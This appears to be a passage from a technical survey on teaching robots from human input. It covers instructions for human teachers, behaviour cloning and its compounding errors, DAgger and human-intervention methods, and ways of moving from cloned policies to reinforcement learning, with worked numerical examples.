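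Cakmak and Thomaz tested whether instructions help, in four online experiments with 280 participants. In the largest, 160 people taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face. For example, a face with 16 features, each with two possible forms, was "angry" if it had a certain shape of brow and mouth, whatever the other 14 looked like. Half of the participants received step-by-step instructions based on the smallest possible set of examples:

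1. Show an angry face.
2. Change all 14 features that don't matter and show the result, which is still an angry face. This rules out all 14 at once.
3. Change the brow and show the result as a face that isn't angry.
4. Restore the brow, change the mouth and show that face as not angry either.

Without instructions, 17 of 80 people gave examples that fully determined the rule, and only one did so with the fewest possible examples. With instructions, 41 of 80 did, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. After that minimum number of examples, the program could classify 82% of all possible faces correctly if its teacher had instructions and 39% if not. Teachers with instructions also finished sooner.

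Many people made mistakes without noticing. Of the 80 who received the steps, 57 reported no difficulty, but only 17 followed them perfectly. Those who reported problems mostly struggled to restore one feature before changing the next. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that saves earlier examples. Alternatively, after the person has shown the two angry faces, the program could change one feature at a time and ask about the result.

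In the second experiment, 40 people got only the general advice that their angry faces should differ widely and the others should be near misses. They did better than unguided teachers but worse than those given exact steps, partly because they didn't know how many examples to give. In two further experiments, with 40 people each, some participants got similar advice for tasks with no known best set of examples. When teaching a program to recognise polar bears, guided participants were ahead after five pictures, but both groups ended with nearly perfect results. When teaching it to recognise a mouse gesture, guided participants took less time and achieved higher final accuracy.

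All four experiments involved simple yes-or-no classifiers. Cakmak and Thomaz report that, in a separate user study, advice from the method of Cakmak and Lopes had similar effects for tasks with several steps. Neither study involved a large neural network, so the size of the gains may be different with today's robots, even if untrained teachers still have the same habits.

### Instructions for a trainer

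- Find out what the agent does with your input before you start. If it tries to maximise total reward, give rewards only for results you want repeated, and check that it can't collect them by going round in a loop. If it uses an algorithm like COACH, judge each action against how the agent has been behaving recently.
- Don't use rewards as hints. Give a hint through a demonstration, a written instruction or a separate button, provided the agent can learn from it.
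- List the decisions the agent has to get right and demonstrate both sides of each one. If a robot should put a cup down and grip it again when it tilts too far, show one cup that is just steady enough to lift and one that is slightly too tilted. Keep everything else the same in that pair.
- Then vary everything that doesn't matter. Include plenty of ordinary cases too, since a neural network can't fill in the rest from a few borderline examples as the diamond-picking learner could.
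- Split a task into lessons if the agent can't yet succeed at the whole of it. Give each lesson its own test, and move on when the agent passes.
- Let the agent act before you add more examples, and choose the next ones from situations where it fails. Sixteen of the unguided teachers in the face experiment said they used such tests to decide what to show.
- Perform the task as the agent should perform it if the recording is for behaviour cloning. Keep exaggerated movements for recordings that you label as explanations, and use those only with a method that can interpret them.
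- When several people will be teaching, write numbered steps that state how many examples to give, and try them out on a few people first. Check the examples they produce instead of asking whether the steps were clear.

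## Copying the demonstrations and correcting the copy

Behaviour cloning trains a first policy on recorded demonstrations. When the policy acts on its own predictions, a small error can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

### The cloning objective

When the actions form a short list, such as the buttons of a game controller, cloning minimises the *log loss*, the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A pair's loss is 4.6 if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.01, over 40 times the loss at 0.9.

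Robot actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the speed of each joint. The oldest approach, *regression*, has the network put out a single action, π(o), and minimises the average of

‖π(o) − a‖²,

the squared distance between that action and the person's. A movement that is 2 centimetres off costs four times as much as one that is 1 centimetre off.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Squared error causes trouble when people solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a post, and half of the demonstrators steer left (−1) while the other half steer right (+1). A policy that steers by x has an average loss of

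½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

The loss is 2 for either safe choice but 1 for their average, x = 0, which takes the robot straight into the post. More demonstrations won't help, because x = 0 minimises the loss. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this averaging as a cause of poor or unsafe behaviour in robot handling tasks.

Robotics researchers therefore often use policies that can represent several separate actions. A *flow-matching* policy learns to turn random noise into an action. In training, the computer mixes a recorded action a with random noise z,

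x = t × a + (1 − t) × z,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives x, t and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 1.

In the example of the post, the first steps lead towards the average, because pure noise contains no information about which action it is paired with. That information increases with t. With standard normal noise, a value of x = 0.3 is about three times as likely to have come from a right turn as from a left turn at t = 0.5, and about 160,000 times as likely at t = 0.8. The later steps therefore lead to +1, and noise that started on the other side ends up at −1. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) uses a closely related process.

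The policy also has to keep steering the same way around the post. If it draws a new action ten times a second, it may steer left, then right, then left again, and still hit the post. If left and right stay equally likely, ten independent draws all agree only once in 512 times. Many robot policies therefore use one draw for the whole detour. They predict an *action chunk*, a sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy uses a new observation.

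Chunks alone don't prevent averaging, since the average of a path round the left and a path round the right goes through the middle. Developers combine them with a method that can represent both paths. As Cadene and colleagues describe, ACT uses a variational autoencoder, a network whose hidden variable can represent the choice of path, while the vision-language-action models π0 and SmolVLA use flow matching.

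### What policies learn from mixed demonstrations

A policy that can represent both options may still learn only one. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block started half a turn away from the target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well, and every training demonstration was paired with its mirror image. All ten diffusion policies trained this way favoured one direction, in 97.6% of attempts on average, and eight never used the other in 50 attempts. The favoured direction varied between training runs.

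The trained networks were at fault, not the diffusion process. When the team calculated the ideal denoising steps directly from the demonstrations, both directions appeared about equally often. The networks had not learned the point at which the two options separate. Their predictions there changed only 5.6% as much as the ideal ones when the input moved from one option towards the other. To fix this, the team matched each action in a training batch with noise close to it, so that different regions of noise lead to different actions. This raised the response to about 45% of the ideal and made the rarer option 6 to 14.6 times as common in three simulated tasks.

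A policy that always turns the block clockwise avoids the crash in the middle, so the collapse may do no harm until something obstructs that route. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that representing several options is not why flow-matching policies do well. They compared flow matching with regression on 28 standard tests, using the same network designs for both. Flow matching won by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mostly ones that demand precision. They also averaged 64 of a flow policy's proposed actions, which should be disastrous if the actions pointed in different directions. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a task of hanging up a tool.

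Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to training the network to compute its action in several steps, with a target for each, and to training it on noisy inputs. A policy with two such steps roughly matched flow matching. When they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, flow matching's lead shrank from 20 percentage points (78% to 58%) to 8 (72% to 64%). Variation between or within demonstrators may therefore account for part of the advantage.

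For a team choosing a policy, these results imply that network design and the use of chunks matter more than the choice between regression and flow matching, except in tasks that require precision.

### How one mistake spoils later steps

Even a policy that copies a single, consistent demonstrator makes occasional mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much extra cost these mistakes can cause. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs at a rate of ε per step in the situations the demonstrator encountered. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most εT, or 0.1 when ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

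But a mistake can take the policy to a situation the demonstrator never encountered, and in the worst case every later step then goes wrong as well. A mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

or about 5. It can be twice as high, because ε is an average over the whole task. All the mistakes might occur at the first step, with a probability of εT = 0.1, and each would spoil all 100 steps. This gives the general bound,

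extra cost ≤ εT × T = εT²,

which is 10, or a hundred times the cost without compounding. A task twice as long has a bound four times as high. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks really are this bad, so no better bound can hold for all of them.

### When cloning avoids the penalty

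Cloning often doesn't need far more data as tasks get longer, despite what the bound seems to imply, because ε can shrink as T grows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by counting whole attempts instead of steps. If the policy departs from the demonstrator at some point in 1% of attempts, it loses at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, however many steps an attempt has.

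Cloning with the log loss finds the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable, and this keeps such departures rare. Given n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the expected loss of reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and R = 1, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.085, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

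The result has three main conditions: one of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly, the demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the policy must use the same network throughout the task. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the cloned policies did no worse as the tasks got longer.

But the demonstrators in those tests were trained policies, and people meet the conditions less well. A person may react to something the camera doesn't show, and then no candidate policy can match them. People also vary what they do, and Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators vary, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with T².

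### Why continuous actions are harder

A policy that presses buttons can be exactly right nearly all the time, but one that sets a steering angle is nearly always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially. For example, an error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

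Their most surprising result is that a cloned policy can make deviations grow even in a *stable* system, in which the effect of a disturbance fades by itself. In a made-up example, a robot's deviation from its path halves at every step if the policy doesn't respond to it. The demonstrations contain no deviations, so the cloned policy may respond wrongly and push the robot further out by 0.6 times the deviation. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

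The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations alone. A response that works in one makes errors grow in the other, and a policy that avoids this by doing nothing fails to imitate the demonstrator. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, as long as the resulting policy responds smoothly to the current situation and any randomness in its actions is the same in every situation. The result describes a worst case, which many real tasks may not resemble.

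More complicated policies can avoid exponential growth in error, and Simchowitz and colleagues suggest this is one reason action chunks and diffusion succeed even when all demonstrators act alike. Cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. In a system that is unstable by itself, such as a pole balanced on end, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error.

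*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent the growth in stable systems. In the made-up example, suppose the policy plans eight actions as if its pushes would shrink the deviation by 20% per step. The planned pushes are 0.6, 0.48, 0.384 and so on, times the original deviation. If the robot carries out all eight, the deviation falls to a third of its original size. A policy that responds to the current deviation at every step would more than double it in the same time.

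The robot has to execute the chunk as well as predict it. In a simulated tool-hanging task, policies were trained to predict action sequences of various lengths, and success rose sharply when the robot executed several of the predicted actions before replanning. This approach usually suits robot arms because the policy sets target positions and a separate, fast controller moves the arm towards them, which makes the system stable. Executing chunks ruined performance on a simulated running robot without such a controller. Long chunks also delay the robot's response if somebody moves an object.

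For unstable systems, the team recommends changing how demonstrations are collected. While the expert performs the task, the computer adds random disturbances to the actions but records what the expert intended. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the policy can learn from the corrections. The team mixes these recordings with undisturbed ones because disturbed recordings alone contain too little of the normal path. With an equal mixture, the bound on the policy's error grows only in proportion to T. Recording the disturbed actions as if the expert had chosen them was catastrophic in tests.

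On the simulated running robot, this method did as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert for corrections. But its experts were trained policies, and a person might struggle with controls that keep shaking. The team also warns that uniform disturbances may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

### DAgger

Random disturbances produce some of the situations a cloned policy will reach, but each policy has its own typical mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's advice for the situations that a particular policy actually reaches. Ross and Bagnell developed it with Gordon as follows:

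1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a first policy.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, when the policy would otherwise spend much of its time in situations a better policy would never reach.

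The guarantee depends on how easily the expert could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that at least one of the policies has

extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant.

ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all the rounds. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the first term is 0.1, as if errors did not compound. If one mistake ruins the task, u is about 100 and the first term is 10 again. DAgger therefore helps most when the policy can recover from its mistakes.

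The proof assumes that the expert can label any situation, that each round provides unlimited data, and that the number of rounds grows roughly with uT. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such a loss, so the guarantee is only a guide for them. The value of ε may also be higher than in ordinary cloning, because the data includes awkward situations that an expert would avoid.

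Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and a track the kart could fall off. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from a small image. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the policy, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With one lap of DAgger data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

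In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right beside an obstacle, a position absent from its training data. DAgger added such positions to the data, and the policy learned to get free. With the best version of DAgger, the character travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250.

Foster and colleagues proved that under their conditions, DAgger's extra questions to the expert bring no general benefit over cloning with the log loss. The racing result doesn't contradict this, because a linear formula almost certainly can't reproduce a person's driving exactly, as the theory's first condition requires. When that condition fails, the data has to come from the places where the policy's errors matter.

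### Taking over only when needed

DAgger is awkward to use with a real robot and a human expert. When the robot is a car, for example, the expert has to say how they would steer it while it doesn't respond to their steering, which leads to late answers and overcorrections. They also have to label many situations that a competent driver would never get into, some of them dangerous.

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative called human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger. A person watches the policy work, takes over when they see fit, brings the robot back to a good position and returns control. The method adds only the parts in which the person was in control to the training data. The person can feel how the robot responds. In earlier driving experiments, HG-DAgger needed fewer labelled examples than ordinary DAgger.

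HG-DAgger does not use the information in the person's decision to intervene. Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning does use it. If a driver takes over as a car skids towards the edge of the track, the takeover shows that the situation was bad, and the driver's actions then demonstrate a way out. If the driver leaves the policy alone, its actions were probably good enough, though perhaps not the best.

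The method turns these judgements into limits on a learned value function. Actions during undisturbed driving must have values on the acceptable side of a threshold, and actions that led to a takeover must fall on the other side. During the takeover, the person's action should rank above the alternatives. The policy can therefore learn both to stay near the middle of the track and to return to it. In driving tests, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions using about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples.

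This approach is efficient because the expert only has to give advice where the policy falls below a "good enough" threshold. Finding the best action in every situation would require advice in all of them. However, training to a threshold may provide no signal to improve on mediocre driving that the expert tolerates.

### Late and inconsistent takeovers

An absence of takeovers may also mean that the supervisor was slow or distracted. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds, and 13% by more than 3.3 seconds. A policy that acts ten times a second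 takes 33 actions in 3.3 seconds, so a method that attributes the takeover to the action just before it can easily pick the wrong action.

The operators were watching recordings and had no robot to protect, so their timing might differ in real work. They also saw every video several times, which could have made them faster. Supervising a real robot is also tiring. HG-DAgger takes less effort than constant labelling, but someone still has to stay alert while the robot works, even when it rarely needs help.

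GAINS handles the inconsistency by learning the spread of possible returns from each action, not just the average. It combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. Suppose a risky movement returns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while a careful one always returns 4. The risky movement has the higher average, 4.5. But if the policy compares only the worst 70% of outcomes, the risky movement scores about 2.1 and the careful one 4, so the policy chooses the careful one. Before each step of practice, the method samples several actions and compares them this way.

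In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, far more often than RLIF, an earlier method that treats every takeover as a precise sign of failure. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations rose by 28 per training run on average. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

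The simulated results are weaker evidence about human corrections than they appear. People decided when to intervene, but a trained policy carried out the correction. For the two tasks where GAINS clearly beat the other methods, the team had trained that policy with GAINS itself. On the two easier tasks, a method that partly imitates the corrections did about as well as GAINS. The real-robot tests are more informative because people supplied both the timing and the actions, but they cover only two tasks.

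Human corrections can also be clumsy, and a policy that always has to imitate them can't become better than its supervisor. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the person's actions to mark a region worth searching. Within that region, the policy can choose whatever action has the highest estimated value, with no penalty for differing from the person, but training pulls it back if it strays outside.

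When a person takes over, ReF-HIL also lowers the value of up to ten robot actions before the takeover, relative to an action learned from successful human experience. The robot acts ten times a second, so this covers delays of up to one second. That would include many late takeovers but not the longest delays in the GAINS experiment, and it may sometimes lower the value of actions that were fine.

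A rescue can also mislead the learner, because when a person completes the task after the robot makes a mistake, the final reward can make the mistake look valuable. Luo and colleagues therefore count only the part under human control as successful experience. Starting from 20 demonstrations per task, their robot reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training on five tasks, including assembling gears and unscrewing a bottle cap.

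Late takeovers affect HG-DAgger differently, because it copies the supervisor's actions and doesn't penalize the robot's actions before the takeover. Its data will show how to recover from serious trouble but contain few examples of the small, early corrections that would have prevented it. The supervisor can supply those by sometimes taking over as soon as the robot starts to drift.

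## Moving from imitation to reinforcement learning

A cloned policy, even one that people have corrected, has learned what its demonstrators did but not how well each action worked. Reinforcement learning adds that information and can make the policy better than its demonstrators. However, the first hours of reinforcement learning often make a good cloned policy worse.

### Why performance often drops at first

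Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function, Q(s, a), alongside the policy and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values. When reinforcement learning begins, the policy already imitates the demonstrator well, but the value function has random weights, so its estimates are meaningless. Suppose the policy grips a cup in a way that succeeds 80% of the time, but the value function assigns 0.1 to this grip and 0.3 to a sideways movement that always fails. Training then makes the sideways movement more probable. The agent has to try it and fail before the estimate falls, and by then the same updates have changed the policy in other situations, because the policy network uses the same weights in all of them.

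Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, using π0.5, the vision-language-action model from Cowling's tests, on six simulated tasks. One method, PLD, lost performance immediately on all six. On a task of putting away a hammer, which π0.5 could already do almost perfectly, PLD needed about 300,000 steps to return to its starting performance, or nearly three hours of practice at 30 steps per second. The team had to write its own version of PLD and left out two of its stages, so the test may understate how well the full method performs.

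### Starting from the cloned weights

The simplest way to carry demonstrations into reinforcement learning is to keep training the cloned network, as AlphaGo and OpenAI's Minecraft agent did. Recent projects usually train the value function before they start updating the policy. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains a robot to insert parts, updates only the value function for the first 20 rounds of practice. It also keeps the random variation in the robot's actions small, so that the value function learns about actions close to the clone's. The policy then trains at a hundredth of its earlier learning rate. A further limit removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 5% in one update, for example from 0.40 to above 0.42.

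*HuMBLE* (2026), on robots that learn to move from human motion, starts with a value function from an earlier training stage. Because that function estimates the returns of a different policy, *HuMBLE* first warms it up by training it for 5,000 iterations with the new policy fixed. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) also keeps the policy fixed while warming up the value function.

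Freezing may not always be necessary. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether a new value function should influence the policy during a warm-up lasting 0.5% of training. Early influence generally improved later results, most clearly on the harder block-moving tasks, although the team had reason to expect harm. The policy was also still learning to imitate during the warm-up, which probably limited the damage from bad estimates.

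Continuing training from the cloned weights suits a small policy and a fast simulator. This training can change any of the agent's behaviour, including the parts that worked. Scherer and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for a model with billions of parameters, because every update has to run the whole model many times.

### Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer

Many agents store their past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from random samples of it. A developer can add demonstrations to the same buffer, as long as each recorded step includes a reward. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) did this for 42 Atari games with a method called DQfD. A person played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game.

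DQfD has no separate policy network. The agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the value function itself has to imitate the player. Before practice, DQfD trains on the demonstrations with ordinary value updates and an extra loss,

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_demo),

where m(a) is 0 for the player's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the player's action has a value of 2.0 and another has 1.5, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3. It falls to zero once every alternative is at least 0.8 below the player's action. Without this loss, an action the player never tried could keep an arbitrary high value, and ordinary updates would spread that value to earlier situations. During practice, DQfD adds the agent's own steps to the buffer but never deletes the demonstrations.

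Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The other learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 games, whereas plain cloning did worse than the human player in every game. Starting with demonstrations in the buffer but treating them like any other data worked less well. In the hardest games, DQfD drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on, probably because the agent was reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful.

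*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) simplified the idea in a method called RLPD, which draws half of every training batch from the earlier data and half from the agent's own experience. With 2,000 demonstration steps and 100,000 steps of practice, uniform sampling would put about five demonstration steps in a batch of 256, while RLPD always includes 128. In the paper's tests, loading the earlier data into the buffer at the start without fixing its share of each batch helped early on, but limited later improvement when that data was plentiful and mediocre. The exact proportion mattered little. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training on real robots, adopted RLPD and lists the method's two other changes as making many updates per step of practice and normalising the value network to keep those updates stable.

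Training on equal parts demonstrations and the agent's own experience, as RLPD does, is now a common component of other methods, but it may not be enough alone. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested RLPD on three robomimic tasks. It learned to lift a cube 99% of the time, but never succeeded at putting a can in a bin or fitting a nut over a peg, even after 500,000 steps. RLPD is a sensible choice when a team has the original recordings and the agent can already succeed sometimes.

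### Starting attempts along a demonstration

For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen started practice games near the end of a recording and gradually moved the starting point back. An earlier method also started games from recorded positions, but without this gradual movement, and Salimans and Chen found that starting from a recording didn't help without it. They also tried moving the starting point back on a fixed schedule and found that on difficult games it should move only when the agent is ready.

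Their agent scored about 16 times as much as DQfD on this game, but it needed about 50 billion frames of practice, or about 26 years of play at 60 frames per second. The method worked much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

*Jump-start* methods, which Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2023, do not need to reset the world to a recorded position. An existing policy, such as a clone, performs the first part of each attempt and then hands over to the learner. As the learner improves, the handover moves earlier. This works on a physical robot, but the clone has to be good enough to reach useful situations. In the task with 20 two-way choices, a clone that is right 90% of the time gets through the first 19 choices in about 13.5% of attempts, so the learner can practise the last choice only in those attempts. An emulator could start every attempt at the last choice.

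A learned simulator, such as Dreamer 4's for Minecraft, can make resets possible again. Starting episodes from points along a demonstration is most attractive when rewards are very rare and a team has few recordings but can restore earlier states. Jump-starting suits real equipment and a cloned policy that is fairly competent but fails late in the task.

### Freezing the clone and learning a correction

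A team can also leave the clone unchanged and train a small second policy to adjust its actions. The robot then carries out

action = clone's action + λ × correction,

where λ limits the size of the correction. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces this *residual* approach to work by Johannink and by Silver and their colleagues, who corrected hand-designed robot controllers. Later researchers applied it to clones, including ones that plan in chunks: the correction can respond at every step while the clone's plan runs.

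In *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), the last layer of the correcting network starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the clone's behaviour. This small network then learns in simulation to shift the robot's target position. The zero start protects the clone's behaviour only until updates begin, when a poor value function can still lead the network to make bad corrections. In Scherer and colleagues' tests, a residual method called Policy Decorator at times fell from near-perfect performance on the hammer task to about 10% within 50,000 steps. Another residual method, ResFit, was much steadier.

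*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) added a human supervisor. When the robot goes wrong, the person's input replaces the learned correction and is added to the clone's action, so the person can adjust the movement without redoing all of it. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and these interventions. The person also judges success, because the cameras couldn't show whether a plug was fully inserted. On real handling tasks with an industrial arm, average success passed 95% within an hour and a half of training, though the person had to supervise throughout.

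Corrections work best when the clone has roughly the right plan but lacks precision. A correction of up to 1 centimetre can align a plug that is 5 millimetres off, but it can't move the plug to a different socket. Dodeja and colleagues also point out that someone has to tune the limit on corrections for each task.

### Choosing among the clone's proposals

A robot can use a value function to choose between actions rather than to train the cloned policy. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, EXPO, in its experiments. EXPO draws eight actions from a cloned policy and makes a slightly edited version of each. The robot carries out whichever of the 16 has the highest estimated value.

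This limits the harm from an untrained value function. If its estimates are pure noise, the agent picks at random among actions that are all close to something the clone proposed. The choice is more dangerous when one of the candidates comes from a new policy that has learned nothing. An earlier method called IBRL compares the clone's action with the action of such a policy, using a value function that also starts from random weights. Dodeja and colleagues tested it in simulation against Q2RL, their own method, with the demonstrations available to all the learners:

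| Method | Can, 100,000 steps | Can, 500,000 steps | Nut, 100,000 steps | Nut, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, unchanged | 60% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| IBRL | 2% | 54% | 0% | 94% |
| RLPD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Q2RL | 76% | 85% | 60% | 81% |

IBRL eventually did best on the nut task, so a method that performs badly at first can still end up with a good result. Early performance matters more on a real robot. While learning to insert a peg with IBRL, the robot twice pressed against the board so hard that the robot shut down. This never happened with Q2RL.

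### Three answers to the initial drop

Dong and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, training the value function on the demonstrations before practice begins, brought little or no benefit and sometimes slowed learning. They tested it on six simulated handling tasks, starting from the same cloned policy with either a pretrained or a random value function. Any early lead from pretraining disappeared.

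Dong and colleagues argue that the two stages need different value functions. Pretraining estimates the return if the agent keeps acting like the clone, while practice needs estimates for the better policy the agent will learn. The two value functions ranked actions differently even when the clone already succeeded nearly every time, and three methods of searching the recorded data for better actions didn't eliminate the difference. A single clone also proposes such similar actions that the value function learns little about alternatives. The researchers therefore train several clones on the same data, let all of them attempt the task, and train the value function on the results. This improved performance by 26% on average over pretraining. With the total number of attempts held constant, adding more clones generally helped, up to the five additional ones they tried.

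These experiments suggest that the warm-up should use fresh attempts. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by setting aside the first 25,000 of 300,000 practice steps to train a value function. The experiments used small policies, and most used EXPO, whose edits are too small for a random value function to do much damage. They therefore don't show that a team can safely skip a warm-up when the value function directly changes the policy.

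Dodeja and colleagues' Q2RL extracts a value function from the clone itself. It assumes that demonstrators choose an action more often the better it is, with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Rearranging this formula gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α × [log π(a | s) + H(s)],

where H(s) is the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the clone's choices are. The team estimates V(s) by letting the clone attempt the task, 50 to 100 times in simulation. If the clone gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. With α = 1, the first action is worth 0.22 more than V and the second 1.98 less. The assumption would also give a high value to something people do out of habit, whether or not it helps.

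During practice, Q2RL keeps this value function frozen to evaluate the clone's actions and trains a second one to evaluate the new policy's. The robot carries out the action with the higher estimate. With one to two hours of practice on a real robot, Q2RL reached 100% success at inserting a peg and 3.75 times the clone's success rate at assembling pipes. In the pipe task, the robot mostly used the clone to grasp and roughly align the pipe, then switched to the new policy to insert it. When the team still split the work between the two policies but started the second value function from random weights, success was about the same, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' result. They kept the extracted values because early behaviour was safer. Q2RL needs action probabilities, which the diffusion and flow-matching policies common in robotics don't readily provide.

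Scherer and colleagues changed the reward instead. They train a small cloned policy, π_clone, and define

reward = α × [log π_clone(a | s) − log p(a | s)],

where p treats all actions as equally likely. With four possible actions, p is 0.25 for each. If the clone gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.03, the rewards at α = 1 are +1.29 and −2.12. The design of the network makes its predictions return to p in unfamiliar situations, where every action then earns about zero. The agent therefore gains by returning to situations the demonstrators visited. Since the clone is already the best policy for this reward, the value function can start out in agreement with it, and early updates have no reason to undo it.

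The robot carries out the average of this small policy's action and π0.5's. This matched or improved on π0.5 in all six simulated tasks, and performance did not drop at the start. The success rate at threading rose from 14% to 92%. The method made no significant progress on a long assembly task, and ResFit did better at putting away a mug.

In the team's only real-robot task, the arm pushed a cube along a marked track with a rounded tip that the cube easily slid off. The agent performed almost perfectly after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. π0.5 succeeded only about half the time when the team instead gave it 50,000 more steps of demonstrations. Practice helped more here because the agent encountered the errors it had to correct. But the reward still measures resemblance to the demonstrators. It can correct a cloned policy that drifts from their behavior while also reinforcing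 their hesitations, so a team that wants to exceed its demonstrators needs a reward based on the task's outcome.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

A KL penalty can accompany any of these methods, and it preserved skills in AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent. In a given situation, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) A(a) − β × Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)].

The first sum is the average advantage of its actions. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets how much that divergence costs. The best policy is

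π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(A(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this solution, π*, into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the third has an advantage of 1 while the others have an advantage of 0. At β = 0.5, the third action's weight before normalization is 0.01 × e² = 0.074, and its probability rises from 1% to about 7%. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220, and its probability exceeds 99%. The probability reaches 50% at a β of about 0.22, so a fairly small change in β can move the agent from mostly copying the demonstrators to almost always choosing the third action.

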